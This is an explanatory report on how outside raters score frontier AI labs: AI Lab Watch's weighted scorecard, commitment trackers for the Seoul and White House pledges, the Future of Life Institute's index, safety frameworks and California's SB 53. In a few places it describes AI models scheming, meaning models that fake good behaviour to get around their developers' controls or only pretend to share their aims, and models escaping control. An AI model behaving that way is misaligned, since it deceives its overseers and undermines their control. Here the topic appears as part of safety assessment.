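# Independent Scorecards and Commitment Trackers for Frontier AI Labs

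## What these scorecards are and what it means to validate a measure

Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch (2025) rates frontier AI companies on what they do about the dangers of their systems. In July 2025, Anthropic had the highest score of the seven companies, at 27%. Google DeepMind scored 21%, OpenAI 17%, and DeepSeek came last with 1%.

Anthropic's 27% is a weighted average of its scores in seven categories. Testing models for dangerous capabilities carries 27% of the weight, and Anthropic scored 44% on it, which accounts for about 12 of its 27 points. Doing safety research, publishing it and helping outside researchers carries 14%, and Anthropic's score of 68% there accounts for between 9 and 10 more. Preparing for "scheming", where a model fakes good behaviour to get around its developers' controls, carries 21%, but Anthropic scored only 3% on it, which added less than one point.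 Stein-Perlman works from public evidence, such as company policies, reports on new models, statements and press coverage, and describes the scores and weights as "largely judgment calls".

### Scorecards, trackers and indexes

People in the field call a company of this kind a lab, however large and commercial it is, and call the most capable general-purpose models frontier models. AI Lab Watch is a scorecard, a published rating of several labs against a list of practices that the rater thinks they should follow. Each thing the rater scores is called an item. For each item, the rater asks whether the lab does a particular thing. Because the rater chooses the items, a lab can lose marks for not doing something it never said it would do. The choice also reflects the rater's view of which dangers matter. Stein-Perlman worries about AI causing an existential catastrophe, so his scorecard has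 a category for scheming and none for user privacy.

A commitment tracker is a published record of whether labs have done what they promised, so the criteria come from the labs rather than the rater. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit watchdog, built its Seoul Commitment Tracker to check whether sixteen companies had kept a promise, made around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish policies on severe risks by February 2025. It found that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise.

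Some promises, such as deadlines, are easy to check. xAI published a draft of its policy in February 2025 and then missed its own deadline for the final version, as Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*. Most promises are vaguer. Besides recording whether companies kept their promises, The Midas Project gave letter grades (six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-) and criticised the vagueness of policies that companies had published. When a tracker grades how well a lab kept its word, part of the grade comes from the rater's own standards, much as it does on a scorecard.

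An index is a larger rating that an institution with a panel or a research team repeats at intervals. The most frequently mentioned example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which appears twice a year and reached its fourth edition in July 2026. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on nine labs under 37 items, from rewards for people who find security flaws to the military use of models. It adds the answers to a questionnaire, which five of the nine labs returned. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and give each lab a letter grade in each of six domains, deciding for themselves how much weight each part gets. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averages them. Anthropic scored 2.66, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and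 Mistral failed. The result is a panel's overall grade for each lab, which nobody outside the institute can trace to one expert's view because the individual grades are confidential.

Anthropic's 27%, B- and C+ are not on the same scale. The percentage is a share of what Stein-Perlman thinks a lab should be doing, the B- is for one set of promises in early 2025, and the C+ is the average of seven opinions about nearly everything the institute could find out by June 2026. Anthropic came first each time, which may mean that the raters are detecting something real about the lab. It may also mean that people who read the same documents and worry about the same dangers tend to agree.

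### Safety frameworks and the line of events

Raters read safety frameworks most closely. These are labs' published policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. METR, a research nonprofit, proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them.

In the usual design, the lab describes a route by which a model could contribute to a disaster, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which that route becomes a serious worry. One of Anthropic's thresholds, in the version that METR compared, is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The lab tests its models against the threshold during training and before release.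 If a model reaches it, the lab must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) more tightly and strengthen its safeguards against misuse. As a last resort, many frameworks have the lab halt if those protections are not ready.

Labs differ in how much of this they adopt. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. The wording is also often loose. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve frameworks, describes commitments so vague that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

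Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and in California they are now a legal duty for the largest developers. The main dates are these:

- July 2023: the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, the seven companies that Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, list. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies say they intend to keep to them until regulation on substantially the same issues comes into force.
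- September 2023: the first safety framework appeared.
- May 2024: sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. They undertook, in the text that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. Four more companies joined later.
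- 10 February 2025: the deadline for those frameworks fell due as the Paris summit opened.
- September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the first law of its kind in the United States.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 came into force.

SB 53 applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Since the start of 2026, a lab that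 ignores its own framework may be breaking the law as well as a promise, and a watchdog has already accused one lab of breaking the law.

The law still lets a lab rewrite its framework, but after a material change the lab must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came near a danger threshold. All four had been among the eight labs that METR listed as having conditions for halting development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement for it. When a lab weakens its framework, a rater who compares the lab only with the framework's current text will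 find no breach, while a rater who uses a fixed list of items will give the lab a lower mark.

### Safety culture and why a measure of it needs checking

A framework is a document that people have to act on. Suppose an engineer finds a worrying test result two days before a launch. Whether she reports it, whether her manager delays the launch, and whether the last person who objected kept their job are matters of safety culture, the shared values and habits that decide how an organisation's people handle safety in practice. The term came into use after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, when the international experts who reviewed it wanted a name for the problems at the plant other than the reactor itself.

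A company's culture may not match its written policy. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but also recorded that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and recommended that the company bring its culture into line with its policy.

A culture measure is a survey, an interview scheme or a set of behavioural signs used to assess safety culture. Each can go wrong in ways that are hard to see from the results. If 90% of staff agree with the survey statement "I can raise a safety concern without harming my career", the lab may be an open place. But it's also possible that the sceptics have left, that people suspect managers can trace their answers, or that most staff have never had a concern to raise. Similarly, if reports of near misses double in a year, the lab may have become more careless, or its people may have become more willing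 to report. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence from outside the measure.

### What a validation criterion has to do

A firm that gives applicants for sales jobs a written test can check whether the test works by hiring people without looking at their scores, then comparing the scores with how much each person sold over the next year. Later job performance is the validation criterion, an outside standard used to check a new measure. The firm would normally express the result as a correlation, which is 0 if the scores have no straight-line relation to sales and 1 if they predict sales perfectly.

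The answer is only as good as the criterion, and a criterion has to meet three demands.

Whatever a test is checked against has to bear on what the test is meant to measure. A firm testing whether applicants can sell could check the scores against sales figures. It would learn little by checking them against punctuality, even if the correlation were strong, because punctuality has little to do with selling.

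It should come out the same with another rater. Suppose the firm has no sales figures and uses a manager's opinion of each employee. If a second manager who knows the same people would rank them quite differently, much of the opinion is noise, and noise hides a real connection. There is an old formula for how much:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{test}} \times R_{\text{criterion}}}$$

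Here $R$ is reliability, the share of the variation in a set of scores that is not random error. If the true correlation between sales ability and what the test measures is 0.6, the test's reliability is 0.8, and the reliability of the manager's opinion is 0.5, the firm will observe a correlation of about 0.38. It may then reject a useful test because its managers' opinions are unreliable.

The criterion also has to be free of contamination by unrelated influences. The manager may have seen the test scores and formed his opinion partly from them. The test will then seem to predict performance when it has only predicted an opinion that its own scores helped form. Researchers doing me-too validation studies worry less about this than they should, because it pushes the result in the direction the test's developer hopes for. Unlike noise, which makes a good test look weak, this kind of contamination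 can make a worthless test look good.

### Why accidents can't serve as the standard

The obvious criterion for a measure of safety culture would be accidents. If a survey of factories is valid, those that score badly should later have more worker injuries, which a researcher can count.

No public record shows an AI lab's model causing a catastrophe, the kind of accident that matters most. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A clean record is weak evidence of which labs are safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful lab has a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a careless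 one 3%. Both would probably go three years without a catastrophe, with a 97% chance for the careful lab and 91% for the careless one.

Lesser harms have happened, but they are hard to attribute to a lab's conduct. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged, and the courts have to determine causation. The Future of Life Institute also notes a reported link between Anthropic's models and a military strike said to have killed around 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the system had been used.

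Incident reports do not fill the gap. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but those reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The yearly summaries that the office must produce from January 2027 will be anonymised and aggregated, so researchers could not use them to check whether the labs with poor survey results had more incidents.

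The case for using outside ratings as a substitute is that they already exist, cover several labs at once, and don't depend on what staff are willing to tell a surveyor. Anyone with a new culture measure could compare its results for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI with the marks those labs already have. Whether the comparison would be useful depends on what the raters look at and how they turn it into a mark, which varies a lot between ratings.

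## AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of recommended practices

### Six labs and 42 practices

On 27 October 2023, a few days before it hosted an international summit on AI safety, the British government published a list of 42 practices that it thought frontier labs should follow. Six labs published their own safety policies the same day, at the government's request, so anyone could compare the policies with the list.

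Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues did so in a rapid review that October. Stein-Perlman was one of the nine authors, and a wider group of 15 researchers did the scoring. They gave a lab 2 points for each practice that its policy met, 1 if the policy might meet it and 0 if it didn't. At least two people scored or checked each entry. The reviewers converted each lab's total, out of 84 points, to a percentage and then a letter grade, with an A starting at 90% and an F for scores below 50%.

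Anthropic came first with 82%, a B. Google DeepMind and Microsoft each got 75% and OpenAI got 74%, all Cs. Amazon got 58%, an E, and Meta failed with 48%.

The reviewers wrote that no company was meeting more than 82% of the practices, which is a little generous because a "maybe" earned half marks. Anthropic's 82% is about 69 of the 84 points, and a lab could reach that total by clearly meeting 27 of the 42 practices and possibly meeting the other 15.

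The reviewers were also marking documents that the labs had written in response to the government's request. Anthropic lost most of its points on controls over training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about users' data. Microsoft lost points on its plans for more capable models because it only referred to a policy that OpenAI hadn't finished. All six labs met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", and the reviewers suspected that the government had worded it too broadly. No lab met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data.

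In this review the government chose the practices and 15 people scored them. Six months later Stein-Perlman took on both jobs himself.

### One person's website

Stein-Perlman announced AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024, according to the dated list of posts on his forum profile. He had collected actions he thought labs should take and rated several labs on them. A friend did most of the web development, but otherwise he worked alone, without funding or institutional backing. He had first wanted the site to attract public attention, but a few weeks before the launch he realised it probably wouldn't. He released it largely to find out from readers whether it was worth continuing.

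Stein-Perlman did continue, and he also added pages outside the scorecard. His newsletter's archive has a page on labs' commitments from May 2024 and one on their integrity from July. By then he also had a page on their lobbying. In May 2025 he replaced the scorecard, writing in the AI Lab Watch newsletter that he had redone it from scratch.

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. His essay from that month on how labs lobby, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), is the latest of the 20 newsletter issues listed in *AI Lab Watch*, a page in the directory Reletter. On his forum profile, he now describes his work as researching donation opportunities and lists the site as previous work.

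The scores below are from 13 July 2025, and some of the information behind them soon went out of date. For example, xAI's 3% doesn't reflect the final safety framework that the company published later that summer. The framework might not have raised the score much, since Stein-Perlman called it "dreadful".

### How the 2025 scorecard works

Each of the seven categories contains items, which are actions a lab could take to make its systems safer. Each item has its own weight, so a lab's percentage for a category is a weighted average, as is its total. Readers can click on a lab's category score to see the details behind it.

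The categories ask labs to do the following:

- Risk assessment: test whether models have dangerous capabilities, partly through uplift experiments, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.
- Scheming risk prevention: prepare for models that scheme, especially when the lab is using those models internally.
- Boosting safety research: do research on extreme risks, publish it, and give outside researchers mentoring and deep access to models.
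- Misuse prevention: prepare to stop catastrophic misuse of models that customers reach through an API, an interface that leaves the model on the lab's own servers.
- Prep for extreme security: prepare to protect model weights and code from the most capable hacking organisations in the world, by the time AI is greatly speeding up research.
- Risk info sharing: tell others about incidents, risks and capabilities, while keeping some capabilities research private.
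- Planning: plan for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and that making them safe is hard.

On 13 July 2025 the AI Lab Watch scorecard had these weights and scores:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
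| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prep for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk info sharing | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Total** | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

As a formula, with $w_c$ for a category's weight and $s_c$ for the lab's score in it, the total is

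$$\text{total} = \sum_{c=1}^{7} w_c \, s_c$$

For Google DeepMind, in the order of the table, that is

$$0.27 \times 29 + 0.21 \times 8 + 0.14 \times 56 + 0.12 \times 4 + 0.12 \times 5 + 0.08 \times 13 + 0.06 \times 26$$

$$= 7.83 + 1.68 + 7.84 + 0.48 + 0.60 + 1.04 + 1.56 = 21.03$$

which rounds to the 21% on the site. The same sum gives 1.54 for DeepSeek, where the site has 1%, presumably because the category scores in the table are already rounded.

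Google DeepMind earned three quarters of its points from risk assessment and safety research. But 51% of the scorecard's weight is on preparation for future dangers, in the categories for scheming, misuse, security and planning. Google DeepMind's 26% for planning is the highest score any lab has in any of these categories. Anthropic got only about 3 of its 27 points from them.

This also explains why Microsoft, which tied for second place in the 2023 review with 75%, has 3% here. The 2023 reviewers called Microsoft's security controls excellent. The 2025 category measures whether a lab is preparing to keep its model weights from the best hackers in the world, and Microsoft has a zero for it. The lower score doesn't mean that Microsoft got worse at security, because Stein-Perlman set a higher standard than the government did.

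He weighted each item by how important its topic currently is for safety and by how much the item can tell an outsider about that topic. An important topic can therefore get little weight if outsiders can't see much of what the labs do about it. He also warned that the items were not exhaustive, since "some important variables are hard to measure".

### What happened to governance and whistleblowing

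The 2024 version had categories for internal governance, deployment, training, security and research on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend). By one critic's count, about 30% of the governance points were for whistleblower protection policies and about 20% were for not using non-disparagement agreements, which stop former employees from criticising the lab. These items were the closest to safety culture of any in either version, because they affect what happens to an employee who objects.

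The 2025 version has no such category, and none of its seven descriptions mentions whistleblowers, staff agreements or boards. An item on one of these could still sit inside a broader category, but it would count for very little, because planning has only 6% of the weight and information sharing 8%, and each category's weight is split among its items.

Stein-Perlman gave no reason for the change when he announced the new version. One likely reason is that he wanted items he could check objectively. In the 2024 launch thread, a commenter suggested a row on transparency, covering whether a lab encourages whistleblowing, whether it reports bad news as well as good, and whether the public can judge its safety culture. Stein-Perlman asked what a lab could publish to show that its safety culture was adequate, and said that items should ideally leave little to private judgement. The commenter had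 no well-formed answer, and neither of them knew of anyone who had worked it out.

OpenAI's treatment of its staff in 2024 shows how hard these items are to score. In *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts, Stein-Perlman discussed a report that whistleblowers had accused OpenAI of making employees waive their right to whistleblower compensation and of threatening to have them prosecuted if they reported violations to the federal authorities. He wrote that, unless the report was exaggerated, OpenAI had crossed a line that no lab had crossed before. A reader then argued that the complaint was probably only about non-disparagement agreements with no exemption for reports to the financial regulator. Stein-Perlman added that the story was probably exaggerated, though the waiver alone still seemed quite bad to him. If he had scored OpenAI on the day of the report, he might have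 wanted to change the score after the discussion.

Journalists reported that OpenAI had threatened to cancel departing employees' equity unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI then released former employees from those agreements, except where the obligation was mutual. A scorecard item on non-disparagement agreements would have gone from a fail to nearly a pass, even though nobody outside OpenAI knew whether current employees felt any freer to speak.

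Despite these problems, dropping the category makes the scorecard less useful for checking a culture measure. If a survey found that staff were afraid to report a bad test result at one lab but not at another, little or nothing in the 2025 totals would reflect that difference. The survey could therefore be right even if its results didn't match the totals, and a match could have another explanation, such as that labs with more money for safety research also have happier staff. The 2024 version would have been a more relevant but less stable standard, and Stein-Perlman withdrew it after 13 months.

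The larger indexes have put more emphasis on whistleblowing. The company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) came out in the same month as the scores in the table. It ranked OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third, the reverse of Stein-Perlman's order, and praised OpenAI as the only company that had published its whistleblowing policy.

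The order of the labs also changed between Stein-Perlman's two versions. A commenter on the 2024 version described OpenAI and Anthropic as the least bad labs on it, whereas in 2025 Google DeepMind was ahead of OpenAI. Stein-Perlman had changed the categories, items and weights, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable, and the new order doesn't show that Google DeepMind improved or OpenAI got worse.

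### Objections and replies

When Stein-Perlman (2025) announced the rebuilt version of the site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote, "I don't feel great about the numbers," and said that he mostly saw the site as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the website then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing, better than any substitute he knew of, and conveyed a lot of real information. One of the site's designers added that without the numbers readers would face a huge amount of prose, and that the numbers show them where to look, which is usually where the labs differ most.

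That justifies the numbers as a kind of index to the text, but it doesn't explain what a number means. Another commenter, Anders Lindström, thought it silly to give scores based on guesswork. When other readers disagreed, he asked them what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, and three months later nobody had answered.

A lab with 100% would have full marks on every item on Stein-Perlman's list, but it wouldn't necessarily be safe, because he says the list is incomplete. Anthropic's 27% is nine times xAI's 3%, but nothing in the method implies that Anthropic is nine times as safe, or that going from 3% to 13% reduces risk as much as going from 27% to 37%. The most defensible reading, suggested by a commenter on the 2024 version, is that the scores compare labs with each other. The top-scoring lab could still be unacceptably dangerous.

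A commenter at the Center for AI Safety, an AI safety nonprofit, raised several objections to the 2024 version. He thought the deployment category really penalized labs for releasing their model weights openly, which lets anyone download and run the model. He argued that it isn't clear open release is always bad, and that Meta had weighed the risks and benefits and held back some image and video models because of deepfakes.

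Another commenter, who had given feedback on the project before the launch, at first thought this was wrong and then changed his mind. A lab could pass the category's first item by having a good rule for when to stop releasing weights, but the later items asked for specific countermeasures that a lab can only apply if it keeps the weights private. A lab with an excellent rule that released the weights of a harmless model would pass the first item and fail the others. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw and that parts of his site contradicted his own principle, though he didn't think fixing it would change any lab's score at the time.

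In the 2025 version, the misuse category covers models offered through an API, and only "once models are capable of enabling catastrophic harm". As worded, it no longer penalizes a lab for releasing a weak model. Meta still scores zero in the category, but so do xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek, so the scores don't show whether labs still lose marks for openness.

The commenter who first saw the flaw thought it was one example of the scorecard demanding particular countermeasures somewhat arbitrarily. He suspected that any list of this kind would have the same problem, and he seems to be right. A rater who scores specific practices will mark down a lab that handles the same danger some other way. Scoring how well the lab handles the danger instead requires more judgement, which readers can't check. Stein-Perlman similarly said that capturing every nuance can make a scorecard less simple and legible.

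The commenter from the Center for AI Safety also objected to the 2024 site's statement that other labs near the frontier published basically no alignment research. He said Meta had published dozens of papers that it called alignment research, and some were not so different from Anthropic's work on training models to follow written principles. He suspected that the site was counting research by people from the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI catastrophe is common. Stein-Perlman thanked him for the criticism and said he disagreed on some of the facts, but didn't elaborate there.

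The new scorecard has a clearer rule. It counts research that focuses on extreme risks, whatever it is called, and help for outside researchers. Meta gets 28% under that rule. Deciding whether a paper focuses on extreme risks still takes judgement, which strongly affects Meta's total because 3.9 of its 4.6 points come from this category. If Stein-Perlman had given Meta the 15% that he gave Microsoft, its total would have been 3% instead of 5%, level with Microsoft and xAI.

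Critics disagreed about how much credit a promise should get. The commenter from the Center for AI Safety complained that labs earned a lot of points for voluntary commitments they could easily break. Another critic thought the site gave OpenAI too little credit for promising 20% of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Stein-Perlman answered that the promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and that this might be quite little by 2027, given how fast the company's computing use was growing.

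More than one commenter thought that Google, after decades of having to protect its systems, did so better than OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the 2024 security scores wrongly showed the opposite. Stein-Perlman said that he shared this impression but couldn't find objective items that would capture it from public information. He therefore published scores that he believed were misleading about Google, with disclaimers in several places on the site. In the 2025 version, Google DeepMind does come first on security, but with only 5% against Anthropic's 3%.

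### How much depends on one person's weights

A commenter who returned to the site months after the launch complained that it still had no information about who Stein-Perlman was, what his credentials were or why anyone should trust it. The commenter from the Center for AI Safety thought the scorecard was too quirky to put pressure on labs, because it reflected one school of thought, in which AI systems that escape human control are the main danger. Someone else in the thread liked the site because people who worry about AI catastrophe could now look up how Anthropic differs from its rivals. He wrote that they often say Anthropic is better without being able to explain why.

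One reader asked for a version with adjustable weights, and Stein-Perlman said he would make a simple spreadsheet. The 2023 reviewers had also let readers try different scores. Something similar is possible with the July 2025 table, and the results are more reassuring than the complaint suggests.

If all seven categories have equal weight, Anthropic scores 26%, Google DeepMind 20%, OpenAI 15%, Meta and xAI 4% each, Microsoft 3% and DeepSeek 1%. Apart from the tie, the order is much the same as Stein-Perlman's. No choice of weights could put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, because Anthropic scores higher in every category. Google DeepMind leads Anthropic in scheming, security and planning, but those three categories would need about 73% of the total weight for it to overtake Anthropic, and they have 39% in Stein-Perlman's weighting.

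The weights matter more for second place. OpenAI scores 32% on sharing information about risks, and Google DeepMind scores 13%. The two labs would tie if that category's weight rose from 8% to about 23% and the other weights shrank in proportion. Someone who considered openness about risks the most important thing a lab could offer might well choose such a weight.

Anthropic's first place doesn't depend on Stein-Perlman's view of which categories matter most, but it may well depend on what he put in them. He chose the items, scored every lab on each one, and decided how the items add up to a category score. Changing the category weights doesn't test any of those choices. The nearest thing to a check is the 2023 review, where Anthropic also came first, by seven points. The government wrote the list for that review and 15 people did the scoring, but Stein-Perlman helped write it up and several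 of the others also worked in AI safety.

### The companion site on dangerous-capability tests

In May 2025, along with the new scorecard, Stein-Perlman launched a second website, AI Safety Claims Analysis. The scorecard's largest category covers whether labs test their models for dangerous capabilities, and the second site looked at whether those tests supported the labs' conclusions. He described the second site as mostly a reference for people working on AI safety, and as far as he knew, almost nobody else was doing this kind of analysis.

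*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) mainly found that labs publish test results and say that the model is safe without explaining how the results support that conclusion. OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological weapons but were not there yet. Of the four tests it reported, its o3 model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't say what result would have led it to a different conclusion.

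He also thought that labs were underestimating their models by testing them badly. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), Stein-Perlman pointed to Anthropic's results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic measured 21% for one version of Claude and 24% for the next, but METR had already got 51% from the earlier version on the same tasks. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable because of differences in infrastructure. Stein-Perlman thought it should have explained whether its own testing was the problem. In another case, Google DeepMind's score on its AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it changed the scoring to allow a model several attempts at each task instead of one.

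These criticisms are more specific than a percentage, and readers can check them against the labs' own reports. They also suggest how much a score for risk assessment can leave out. A rater who records only whether a lab ran a test and published the result would not notice if the test was run badly.

Stein-Perlman wasn't sure that any of this mattered much, and he didn't expect test results to have much effect on what labs did. His *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) describes how, by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had stopped claiming that their best models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. The labs now said that the models might have them, but that filters blocked harmful answers and security measures kept extremists from stealing the weights. To check those claims, outsiders would have to judge the filters and the security,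 and the labs publish less about these. Stein-Perlman had planned to extend the site to cover safeguards, and in July he added a page on those of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, but he stopped two months later.

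## Trackers of the Seoul and White House commitments

Stein-Perlman chose the criteria and then graded the labs on them. A commitment tracker starts from what the labs have already signed, which should leave the rater with less to decide. How much less depends on how precisely the commitments are worded. The Seoul commitments contain one clear deadline and a page of promises that are much harder to check.

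### What the companies signed in Seoul

Nine of the sixteen companies that agreed to the commitments in May 2024 were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Others joined later, and the British government added them to its page on the commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. The newcomers were apparently 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA, based on METR's later lists. DeepSeek never signed, so a tracker of these commitments can't list it as failing to meet them.

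The Seoul commitments, as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, have eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. Companies are to identify, assess and manage risks effectively (paragraphs I to V), be accountable for doing so (VI), and be suitably open with outsiders about it (VII and VIII). The undertaking to publish a safety framework comes before the numbered paragraphs.

| Promise | What an outsider can check |
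|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework on severe risks before the summit in France | Whether the document exists and when it appeared |
| I. Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment | Which tests the lab reports, but not the ones it leaves out |
| II. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, with explanations and examples | Whether the thresholds, explanations and examples exist. Whether they are adequate is a judgement |
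| III. Explain how protections will keep risks within the thresholds | Whether there is an explanation. Whether the protections would work is a judgement |
| IV. Set out what the lab will do at a threshold and, in the extreme, neither develop nor deploy the model | The wording at any time, but the conduct only once a model gets there |
| V. Keep investing in the ability to do all this | Very little, since the text names no amount |
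| VI. Keep to I–V, with roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | Sometimes who holds the roles, rarely whether the resources are sufficient |
| VII. Report publicly on I–VI, except where the risk or the loss of commercial secrets would be out of proportion to the benefit | What the lab reports, but not whether it had good reason to leave something out |
| VIII. Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing the risks and the framework | Whether there is an explanation |

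A rater can settle the first row by looking up a date. Paragraph VIII is nearly as easy, but the words "if at all" mean that a lab could satisfy it by announcing that no outsiders take part. Raters argue most about Paragraph II, which lets companies define thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, or by safeguards and the setting in which people use the model. It also stipulates that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. This gives raters at least one standard that the companies themselves accepted, and a threshold too vague to test fails it.

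Two other parts of the text give companies leeway. The text defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a company whose models trail the best could argue that most of the paragraphs don't yet apply to it. That company would still have promised to publish a framework. The companies' approaches also "may evolve in the future", provided that they publicly explain the changes and the reasons for them.

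The companies also affirmed a list of current best practices, from red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) to building AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges. The list covers the same eight subjects, in the same order, as the commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. These practices could be checked without a new framework, and a group of academics checked the White House version.

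### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

Tyler Johnston, the executive director of The Midas Project, put the Seoul Commitment Tracker online on 10 February 2025, the day of the deadline. He announced it on the forum LessWrong and called it a report card for the companies' policies.

Johnston's tracker compares each of the original sixteen companies with every component of the Seoul commitments. It separately grades the companies' policies as written and, where he had evidence, as implemented, largely by his own idea of a good policy.

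The Midas Project found that six of 16 companies had fully met the commitments and ten had not. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, divides those ten into four that had partly met the commitments and six that had fallen short.

At most nine companies scored between Anthropic's B-, the highest grade, and the six F's. The F's most likely went to the six original signatories that had no framework for severe risks, namely IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Meta and xAI had published something by then, so they were probably two of the four partial cases.

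The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at all the companies, even those that had met the commitments, such as OpenAI and Microsoft. It gave some credit to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that act on their own and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

Johnston told readers, "Don't take the grades too seriously", and described them as one opinionated view. The warning is fair, because a company can lose marks for missing the deadline, writing a vague threshold or failing to do what it wrote, and readers can't tell which from the letter grade. The split into met, partly met and not met is more useful for readers who only want to know whether a company kept its word.

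Johnston had hoped for more from the policies. Supporters often expect a race to the top, in which companies compete on safety to attract staff and public trust, or expect the policies to serve as trials for later regulation. Johnston saw little urgency or rigour, and thought the policies differed mostly in how vaguely companies wrote them while still claiming to manage risk.

Johnston planned to update the tracker as companies released or modified their policies, but its dated results are all from February 2025. ITU's report came out after June of that year and still had the same split of six, four and six. Unlike AI Lab Watch, whose author announced when he stopped, the tracker has no closing announcement, so it is safest to read its grades as judgements made in February 2025.

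Anthropic's B- was for version 2.0 of its framework, from October 2024, and the company has issued seven later versions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also updated their frameworks. The Midas Project has since accused a lab of breaking SB 53.

### METR's list of published frameworks

METR posted a list of safety frameworks on 8 February 2025, two days before the tracker appeared. The list does not grade the frameworks. METR says that listing a document does not mean endorsing its substance, and hopes the list will make comparison and criticism easier.

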